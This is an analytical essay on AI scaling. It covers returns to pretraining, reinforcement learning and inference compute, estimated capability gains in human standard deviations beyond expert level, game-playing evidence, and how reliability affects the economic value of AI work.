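Some claims hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Rankings are the simplest example, though they can still differ between benchmarks. Vaintrob describes two models on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems. One solved about 60% of the easier problems and 5% of the hardest, while the other solved about 40% and 20%. Which model is better at math depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

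Exchange rates between kinds of compute also don't depend on how scores are scaled. Suppose that ten times the training compute and a hundred times the inference compute would each raise a model's score on some test from 60% to 70%. The two would still be equivalent if the scores were squared or converted to index points, because equal scores stay equal. The same is true of the claim that one method needs a third of another's compute to reach a given score. These rates can change with the test and with the score, but measuring them doesn't require equal units of capability.

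The choice of scale also doesn't affect forecasts of concrete events. If a trend implies that an agent will complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2029, the date is the same whether the graph shows hours or doublings. The significance of such an event is a separate question. Lewis warns that forecasters often extend a trend to a threshold and then assume that crossing it will transform the economy, so their conclusion depends mostly on the threshold.

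He accepts that we can say something about the size of gains. People can often rank large differences, and would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, capability is surely closer to being proportional to the index than to the index raised to the 250th power. So a forecaster could defend a claim that one jump was far larger than another, but a claim that two jumps were equal needs much more precision.

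## Do pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute give the same returns?

Available estimates of how much one kind of compute can substitute for another suggest that a tenfold increase improves capability most in pretraining, less in inference and least in reinforcement learning. These estimates rest on limited evidence, and the gain from each kind of compute also depends on how much of the others a developer uses.

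### Larger pretraining runs

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known test of a larger pretraining run with little reinforcement learning on top. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that it was perhaps the only model with a solid tenfold increase in effective compute over GPT-4. It didn't strike him as much better overall than models trained with far less compute, although it beat OpenAI's other models in many respects. He had a similar impression of Grok 3, another very large model. He noted that Grok 3 seemed too small for its training budget, probably because xAI wanted it to be cheap to run, and that this would have reduced its gain from scale.

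Constant returns to pretraining could have produced the same disappointment, because the usual gain would still have looked poor next to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. At about 9 points on Epoch AI's index per tenfold increase in compute, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute and no better methods would score about 135, while o1 scores 143. Epoch AI found that o1 beat GPT-4.5, which probably had more training compute, even on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers.

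Greenblatt also thought that OpenAI probably hadn't applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 effectively, because this is inconvenient with such a large model. GPT-4.5 is therefore a poor guide to how much a larger base model helps after full training.

Public evidence about larger runs in 2026 is sparse. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its pretraining and can now match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, judging by a scaling law fitted to small models. This compares two methods at the same capability, so it doesn't show how much either would gain from ten times the compute. Magic's pretraining runs vary compute, but the largest used only a twentieth as much as GPT-4.

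### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

OpenAI announced o1 with two graphs of its score on AIME, a math competition for high-school students. One plotted the score against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both appear to be logarithmic and to span about a hundredfold increase in compute.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compared the slopes. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more compute. A graph from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, supports this estimate, showing that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute raised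 the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

The arithmetic is roughly right. Fitting a straight line to the o1 figures gives 4,000 times the compute, and fitting a logistic curve gives 11,000. For the o3 figures, the same methods give 7,000 and 4,500.

The figures are less certain, because they come from one company and one type of math test, and Ord read them off the graphs by eye. Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate of compute needed, because the slope determines an exponent. If a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute had raised the score by 40 points instead of 33, going from 20% to 80% would take 1,000 times the compute.

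Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes similar objections and argues that newer methods have probably improved the slope. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), in which one recipe's score rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, a common method. If OpenAI doubled its slope, going from 20% to 80% would take only 100 times the compute, the same as for inference. But the experiments were much smaller than o1's training.

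Ord links the low slope to how little a model learns from each attempt. In reinforcement learning, a model often generates thousands of tokens and is told only whether the result was right or wrong. Ord estimates that this provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. Commenting on a forum copy of Ord's essay, *How well does RL scale* (2025), Jacob Hilton pointed out that a constant disadvantage in information per operation would shift the curve to the right without flattening it.

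Hilton suggested that longer answers could reduce the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord replied that answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during DeepSeek's R1 training run. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the gain per tenfold increase. Developers could avoid some of this loss by limiting the length of answers.

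### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of these returns, using over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. They fitted an S-curve to each run:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

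C is reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling depended on the recipe. The team's recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61%, higher than those of the established recipes they tested. With their starting recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. A developer who compared methods on short runs could therefore choose the wrong one. Many other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

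These runs leveled off far more abruptly than OpenAI's. In one comparison, B was about 2 for ScaleRL. At that value, a model has made 1% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so another tenfold increase adds almost nothing. Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts corresponds to a B of 0.3, if scores run from 0 to 100%. One possible reason for the difference is that Khatri and colleagues trained a fixed model repeatedly on the same 53,000 problems, while OpenAI could add new tasks and change the model.

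In board games, individual training runs can level off while the best result keeps rising with more compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 agents of different sizes to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Each agent's playing strength followed an S-curve. But the best strength available at each level of compute rose steadily, by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, until play was perfect. A player with a 500-point lead in Elo, the rating system used in chess, wins well over 90% of games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same pattern for Connect Four and Pentago.

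Single-player games can also show constant returns when agents are rated against each other. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) rated agents by how often one outscored another on the same game levels. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the ratings by 241 Elo points in the shooting game Starpilot and 224 in the survival game Craftax, and the trend held when they extended it by up to two orders of magnitude. The agents' raw game scores were much harder to extrapolate.

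For language models, the more recent evidence is mixed. Meta reports that Muse Spark's accuracy on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps, and that accuracy on held-out tasks also grew smoothly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) tested a straight line against an S-curve on two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. Both curves fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on math and code leveled off. A doubling is less than a third of an order of magnitude, so even this test gives little evidence about the next tenfold increase.

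### More attempts and longer reasoning

One way to use more inference compute is to let a model try a problem many times. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts.

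Those bugs come with tests that identify a working fix. Without such tests, you need another way to pick out the right answer, and the benefit of more attempts soon levels off. On a set of math problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share that one model solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%. But with the usual ways of choosing a final answer, such as taking the most common one, its score rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Extra attempts also don't help if the model has almost no chance of success. The Pythia models solved none of the competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

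The other way is to let a model reason for longer before answering. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly raises reasoning models' scores from 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. He saw this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and with several OpenAI models on the first ARC-AGI test. In other cases, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. In Hex, Jones found that a trained agent's strength followed an S-curve as it searched more moves ahead, so more search eventually stopped helping too.

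More training can raise the point where extra thinking stops helping. One commenter on *How well does RL scale* argued that this is the main reason to do reinforcement learning, since GPT-4 with unlimited time still wouldn't match GPT-5. Ord's exchange rate applies only to scores that a model can reach through either more training or more thinking.

### How the kinds of compute combine

Jones also found that a Hex agent with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the inference compute to play equally well. If the same ratio holds for another tenfold increase, a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a 225-fold increase in inference compute.

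Ord assumes that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining, citing Jones and an estimate from Epoch AI, although Jones's own figure is 225. He also thinks reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. He concludes that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. With Jones's figure, the required increase in reinforcement learning is about 50,000-fold. In the comments on *How well does RL scale*, Hilton guessed at a smaller disadvantage for reinforcement learning, which implies an increase of between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. All these estimates give reinforcement learning a lower return than pretraining, but they differ by a factor of up to 1,000, and Jones's figure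 comes from a board game, so it may not apply to language models at all.

The kinds of compute also make one another more productive. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning made the first reasoning models somewhat better at a fixed answer length, but that most of the gain came from their new ability to use chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the scores of earlier GPT models to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three math and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, including one pair from Anthropic, the central estimate was that the combined gain from additional training and longer thinking equaled about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. Results for the Anthropic pair suggested that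 the two contributed about equally.

The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute to achieve that tenfold gain. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length, it produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Reasoning models also showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, and little on GeoBench and a creative-writing test. Math and science tests suit these models well, so the average gain across all tasks is probably less than tenfold.

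Better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining loss predicted a model's score after reinforcement learning more accurately than its score before. For the smallest model tested, pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling on its score. Khatri and colleagues found a much higher ceiling for a larger model, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

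Reinforcement learning can also make repeated attempts less useful. Cheng and colleagues found that on math, reinforcement learning often raised a model's accuracy on one attempt but lowered the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts. The model used its most common strategies more often and some rarer ones less often. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, accuracy on one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. So the return on inference compute depends on the model's training method and training tasks.

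### Why a new kind of compute gives a temporary burst

Spending on one kind of compute can grow much faster than total spending if it starts as a tiny share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, while leading companies often spend tens of millions on pretraining a model. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on it raises the total training cost by 9%. Once the two cost the same, as an xAI chart suggested they did for Grok 4, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

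The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that in 2025, reinforcement learning for reasoning models typically took 10^23 to 10^24 operations, while the largest training runs took over 10^26. It also reports that developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute about tenfold every three to five months.

Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 0.1% of it. The developer increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months until it makes up half of the total, and pretraining gets the rest. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 9 index points, as in the LLaMA families, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 5, an invented figure.

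| Month | Reinforcement learning's share of training compute | Its growth over the past four months | Points gained over the past four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 10-fold | 7.1 |
| 8 | 3% | 10-fold | 7.0 |
| 12 | 20% | 10-fold | 6.4 |
| 16 | 50% | 4.3-fold | 3.4 |
| 20 | 50% | 1.7-fold | 3.3 |
| 24 | 50% | 1.7-fold | 3.3 |

With pretraining alone, the developer would gain 6 points a year. It instead gains 20 in the first year and 10 in the second, even though the gain from a tenfold increase in each kind of compute stays constant. Someone who counted only total training compute would calculate a return of 29 points per tenfold increase in the first year and 14 in the second, and might conclude that returns had fallen sharply. The second-year gain stays above 6 points only because the example adds the gains from the two kinds of training. If both kinds improved many of the same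 skills, progress would slow further.

A burst like this could explain much of the faster progress on capability indices since 2024. Inference compute can also produce one, but users' budgets limit how much can be used. In the comments on *How well does RL scale*, Ord notes that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and he doubts that most would pay more than $10, so a thousandfold increase in inference compute per question would be unaffordable until costs fell. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability level is falling about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to solve the same share that December.

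### Has the slowdown come?

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted in *How far can reasoning models scale* that the compute used for reinforcement learning could catch up with the largest training budgets within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. That October, Ord thought that developers might manage one more tenfold increase, but that scaling would no longer be cheap after that.

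Progress on Epoch AI's index hadn't slowed by autumn 2026, whereas in the example the yearly gain halves. The main hint of a slowdown is Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal time horizons with projections, which covers only a few months.

It may be too early to see the effect. At the growth rates in the example, reinforcement learning would go from 10^23 or 10^24 operations in spring 2025 to half of the largest training budgets between about February and July 2026. Slower growth would push those dates back, and models are released some months after training begins. But the starting point is disputed. Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* that o3's reinforcement learning had already used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, which is at least 20 times The Decoder's figures. If that is right, the burst should have ended sooner, and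 the steady progress of 2026 would need another explanation, such as better training methods, a wider range of training tasks or faster growth in total compute.

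## How much does a tenfold increase buy once AI is as good as human experts?

Forecasters can also measure AI progress in units based on differences between people, and can try to extend that scale past the best person alive. The usual unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out a group is. If ability in a profession follows a normal distribution, someone one SD above the median does better than 84% of the group, someone two SDs above does better than 98%, and someone three SDs above does better than 99.9%.

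In a June 2025 estimate for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that once AI matches top human researchers, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 SDs, along with three times the copies and 1.25 times the speed. He means increases from better algorithms, which a developer can use to make a model cheaper, faster or more able. The 1.2 SDs is the gain that remains after the developer uses part of the improvement for copies and speed.

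### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's main evidence is how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on exams that people also take. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts GPT-3.5 at about the 40th percentile on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the text-only GPT-4 at the 83rd, a gain of 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt lists gains of 0.5 to 1.9 SDs on several exams but leaves out some results outside that range, such as a gain of 2.6 SDs on the bar exam and no gain on the writing part of the GRE, a graduate admission test. The average gain over the seven bar, LSAT, SAT and GRE results is 1.0 SDs. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, so the average gain is 0.7 to 1.0 SDs per tenfold increase.

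That average depends heavily on who else takes the exam. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models with 1,255 trainee plastic surgeons on their yearly exam. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, which put it at the 3rd percentile, and GPT-4 answered 78% correctly, which put it at the 97th, a gain of 3.8 SDs. The trainees all know roughly the same material, so their scores are close together and a model can overtake nearly all of them with a moderate gain in accuracy.

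Greenblatt also cites programming contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by OpenAI, puts o1-preview at the 62nd percentile on the contest site Codeforces, o1 at the 89th and an early version of o3 at the 99.8th. These are gains of 0.9 and 1.7 SDs, though Greenblatt describes both as about 1. He reports that OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he finds it plausible that o1 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1-preview. But if reinforcement learning was still a small part of total training compute, increasing it tenfold barely changed the total. More inference compute can also raise scores without further training. OpenAI raised a specialized version of o1 from the 93rd percentile to the 98th, or 0.6 SDs, by choosing among many attempted solutions.

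AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, suggests a much higher return. Greenblatt read its learning curve by eye and found that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to slightly above the best. He counts this as a gain of about 1.9 SDs for a bit less than three times the compute, or around 4 SDs per tenfold increase. He widens his estimate to 2–4 SDs, partly because progress within a single run can look faster than progress between separate, well-designed runs.

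AlphaGo Zero also relied on searching ahead during play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports a final Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The rating without search is lower than that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion. Greenblatt thinks that without search, the return might be closer to 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

His last piece of evidence is brain size. People whose brains are one SD larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume is 20 successive 12% increases, which gives a gain of 6 SDs. If volume corresponds to a model's size instead of its training compute, tenfold compute makes the model only about 3.2 times as large, and the gain falls to 3 SDs. With other assumptions included, the range is 2–6 SDs.

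This is the weakest of the four arguments. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reviews studies that found correlations of between 0.24 and 0.39 between brain size and intelligence, but these don't show that a larger brain causes all of the difference in intelligence. Greenblatt notes that aging and genes could affect both. The review also reports that the sexes differ substantially in brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence. No one has a brain anywhere near 20 SDs larger than average. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, though it raises his estimate.

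| Evidence | What increases tenfold | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Effective training compute | 0.7–1.0 on average |
| Programming contests | Reinforcement learning compute | 0.9–1.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Training compute within one run | 2–4 |
| Brain size | Brain volume, or compute inferred from it | 2–6 |

The two rows about language models support an estimate of about 1, but those models were mostly within the human range, and the estimate is for models at the top of it.

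### Beyond the best human

Greenblatt uses two models to extend the scale of human ability past the best person. In the rank-order model, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank in its profession 20-fold, for example from 1,000th to 50th. Once the AI ranks first, the ranking continues across imaginary copies of the Earth, so a further 20-fold improvement makes it as good as the best person across 20 Earths. In the standard deviation (SD) model, each tenfold increase adds 1.2 SDs of ability, however far ahead the AI already is.

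The models give the same result for someone in the top 5% of a profession, because going from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 is a gain of about 1.2 SDs, but their results diverge at higher skill levels. The table starts with an AI that equals the tenth-best person in a profession of 2 million, who is 4.4 SDs above the median.

| Effective compute, relative to the start | Rank-order model | SDs above the median | SD model | SDs above the median |
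|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10th best | 4.4 | 10th best | 4.4 |
| 10 | Best of 2 Earths | 5.0 | Best of 50 Earths | 5.6 |
| 100 | Best of 40 Earths | 5.6 | Best of 110,000 Earths | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | Best of 800 Earths | 6.1 | Best of 900 million Earths | 8.0 |

In both models, the developer also gets 27 times as many copies, each running about twice as fast.

Each model has constant returns in its own unit. The rank-order model's returns shrink when measured in SDs (0.6, then 0.5), while the SD model's returns grow when measured in rank, with its three steps improving the AI's rank about 500-fold, 2,000-fold and 9,000-fold. This is the same problem as with index points and hours, and human data can't settle it because there are no people at these levels.

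Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall. He suspects that the rank-order model is more accurate around the top of the human range, where AI has historically taken a long time to pass the best people, but that it predicts progress that is too slow above that range. For example, he thinks the best Go program that could be built with 10^25 operations would have three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than one that just beats the best human, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. In the rank-order model, getting that far takes about seven tenfold increases, so his example counts against the model only if the true figure is in the lower or middle part of his range.

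The Earths at the end of the table are also not literal. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limit at 7 to 9 SDs above the median, so even an enormous number of Earths might not produce anyone at 8.

### What happened in games

Games are the best-measured case of AI passing through the whole human range. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about four. A straight line fitted the programs well from novice level to far above the world champion, so there is no sign that returns changed much when programs overtook the best humans.

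According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the best player on record, and programs took about 49 years to cross that range. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, crossing it takes almost nine such increases.

These ratings can be roughly converted to SDs. An average club player is rated around 1,500, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). If the best player ever is four or five SDs above that, one SD is about 280 to 350 points, and each tenfold increase in computing power adds 0.7 to 0.9 SDs. This is a little below Greenblatt's figure, but it applies to compute used during play. Newer programs also had better algorithms, so the effect of compute alone may be smaller. The team behind Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, expected 200 points.

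For Go, Thompson and colleagues found almost the same return, 246 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but compute explained only 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess. By Greenblatt's reading, AlphaGo Zero gained 1,600 points for less than three times the compute, about 15 times the rate Thompson and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because Greenblatt's figure is for training and theirs is for play, but the gap is still a reason to put less weight on a single program's learning curve.

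How much a program can still improve after passing the best humans depends on the game. Draughts programs passed the best humans in 1994 and reached perfect play in 2007, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). In chess, the best program in 2021 was rated 665 points above the highest human rating. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) estimates that perfect chess would rate no higher than 3,500 or 3,600, because slightly randomized versions of the top programs could score at least 10–15% against any opponent, mostly by drawing. Rating lists differ by about 200 points, so it's unclear how close today's programs are to that limit. But once a program plays perfectly, more compute can only help it exploit weaker opponents.

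In Go, the lead looks far larger. AlphaGo Zero's rating is almost 1,400 points above the 3,800 that Thompson and colleagues give for Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. With that gap, Shin would win about one game in 3,000.

In July 2026, Shin beat KataGo, one of the strongest current programs, 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Few in the Go world had expected him to win the match, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The head start was worth about 17 points of territory, and he won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. In faster, casual games with the same head start, the program FineArt beats professionals about 90% of the time, Lantz reports in *Go Lives*.

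Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and KataGo would probably have done better with more time. But the match suggests a lead can look overwhelming in Elo points and still be modest in points of territory, because a small, reliable advantage is enough to win nearly every even game.

### Is human spread a fair unit?

The size of an SD depends on the comparison group. OpenAI's specialized version of o1 was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces, about two SDs above the middle, but only at the 49th at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the world's best school-age programmers. Greenblatt acknowledges a related problem in his estimate, which is about SDs within a profession but draws on exams such as the SAT, which a much broader group of people take.

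The distance from average to expert also differs between fields. The forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the range of human IQ from three standard deviations below average to three above spans about two orders of magnitude of effective training compute. That is three standard deviations per tenfold increase, several times the figure for chess. Both figures could be right because the skills differ, but then there is no single return per tenfold increase to extrapolate.

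AI abilities are also uneven. Greenblatt expects that when AI matches the top experts in a profession, it may already be far better than any human at some parts of the job. An average across all parts of the job could hide a weakness that slows down everything else. But an AI that is weak in one skill may also find another way to reach its goal.

Physical limits cap some skills. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error of three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, so at that rate it would reach zero after nine more tenfold increases. The error will almost certainly level off before then, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors later. An AI forecaster could be many standard deviations better than any human and still be only a degree or two more accurate.

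### Do results since mid-2025 fit?

Contest percentiles can't test the estimate much further. Adding 1.2 SDs to o3's Codeforces result would put a model at about 1 in 44,000, and no group of contestants is large enough to measure another 1.2 SDs beyond that.

A rougher check uses Epoch AI's index, on which GPT-4 scored 7 points higher than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also did about 1 SD better on exams. If 7 points still equal 1 SD, the 16-point rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 equals 2.3 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, while Anson Ho's best guess for efficiency implies about 50-fold. These growth rates imply a gain of between 1.2 and 1.8 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute.

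That fits Greenblatt's estimate, but the result depends heavily on how index points are converted to SDs. On Codeforces, o3 beat o1 by 1.7 SDs with an index score only 4 points higher. At that rate, the same 16 points would equal 6.6 SDs, or at least 3.6 SDs per tenfold increase. Recent progress is therefore compatible with a gain of about one SD per tenfold increase, but also with three times that on skills that suit reinforcement learning.

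Greenblatt suggests testing this more directly by timing how long AI takes to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best few. He puts that gap at about 3 standard deviations. If AI crossed it in two years, as he supposes for illustration, it would gain about 1.3 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, at the rate of compute growth he uses. It may be too early to run this test, since neither of the top models of November 2026 met Epoch AI's own standard for an employee.

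## Does the economic value of a capability gain rise as AI approaches expert level?

Even if each tenfold increase in compute added the same amount of ability, the economic value added could rise or fall from one increase to the next. Value is convex in ability if each equal gain in ability is worth more than the one before. If value is convex near expert level, each tenfold increase in compute could add less ability than the last on every technical measure and still earn developers more.

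### When checking stops paying

Suppose a job costs 100 when a person does it, and an AI can attempt it for almost nothing. A person checks the result for 20 and redoes the job if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost is 20 + 100 × (1 − p), so the employer saves

100 − 20 − 100 × (1 − p) = 100p − 20

Below a success rate of 20%, using the AI loses money. Above it, each percentage point of reliability saves 1.

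The employer could also skip the check. If an unnoticed failure costs 1,000, the saving becomes 100 − 1,000 × (1 − p), which is more than the saving with the check once p is above about 97.8%. Above that point, each extra percentage point of reliability adds 10 to the saving instead of 1, and the saving reaches 100 if the AI never fails.

Value is therefore convex in reliability until it hits the ceiling. Whether it is also convex in compute depends on how quickly failures become rarer as compute grows. The table is based on the assumption that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining failures, the rate at which reducible loss falls in the Chinchilla fit.

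| Compute, relative to the start | Success rate | Better option | Saving per job | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | Check | 70.0 | – |
| 10 | 93.0% | Check | 73.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 95.1% | Check | 75.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 96.6% | Check | 76.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 97.6% | Check | 77.6 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 98.3% | Don't check | 83.2 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.8% | Don't check | 88.2 | 5.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.2% | Don't check | 91.8 | 3.5 |

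The value of each further capability gain shrinks at first, jumps more than fivefold when the employer stops checking the AI's work, and then shrinks again. Returns therefore increase only once in a single job.

The burst would come at different times for different jobs. If a failure costs only 200, skipping the check pays once the AI succeeds 80% of the time, but if a failure costs 10,000, the AI must succeed 99.8% of the time. If jobs were spread evenly across orders of magnitude of failure cost, each tenfold increase in compute would remove the need for checking in about the same number of jobs, and total value would rise fairly steadily. Returns would grow for a while if many jobs required a success rate just above what current models achieve.

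The example also assumes that checkers catch every failure and never spoil good work. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence even when it overlaps with what they already know. In this model, above some level of capability, the AI does better alone than the person does, with or without its help. If the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person.

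### Weak links and superstars

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known argument for convexity in 1993. He named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's explanation that one failed step in an O-ring process ruins the whole product, so making some steps more reliable raises the value of the others. Imas gives everyday examples in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

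Suppose a product is sound only if all ten steps in making it go right. If nine of the steps each succeed 80% of the time, raising the tenth step's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.13 points to the chance of a sound product. If the nine succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.91 points, about seven times as much. Returns therefore grow if AI improves at many steps together. If AI does only one of the ten steps and the others don't change, each extra point of reliability is worth the same.

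Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the rest. Suppose the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and a worker divides ten hours equally among five tasks. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 2.5 hours on each of the other four instead of two. The product improves even if the machine does its task only 41% as well as the worker did. The last task is much harder to automate because the worker by then spends all ten hours on it, so the machine would have to do it five times as well as the worker originally did.

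The example puts no limit on how much extra time helps, so it exaggerates both effects. But it shows how the same O-ring logic can make early automation easy and complete automation hard. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once, so adoption can come in jumps even when the technology improves smoothly.

Reliable AI can also reduce checking by doing several steps in a row. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model firms that let AI carry out a "chain" of neighboring steps without a person in between. They find that productivity rises non-linearly with AI quality, and they expect chains to get longer as AI becomes more reliable. We can extend the checking example, with the same costs, by assuming that one check costs 20 however long the chain is and that a failure means redoing the whole chain by hand.

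| Success rate per step | Best chain length | Saving per step, with chains | Saving per step, checking every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 71 | 70 |
| 99% | 5 | 91 | 79 |
| 99.9% | 14 | 97 | 80 |

With chains, raising reliability from 90% to 99% saves 20 per step, compared with 9 if someone checks every step. Going on to 99.9% saves another 6, compared with 1. Chaining therefore makes high reliability more valuable, though the savings still flatten as they approach 100.

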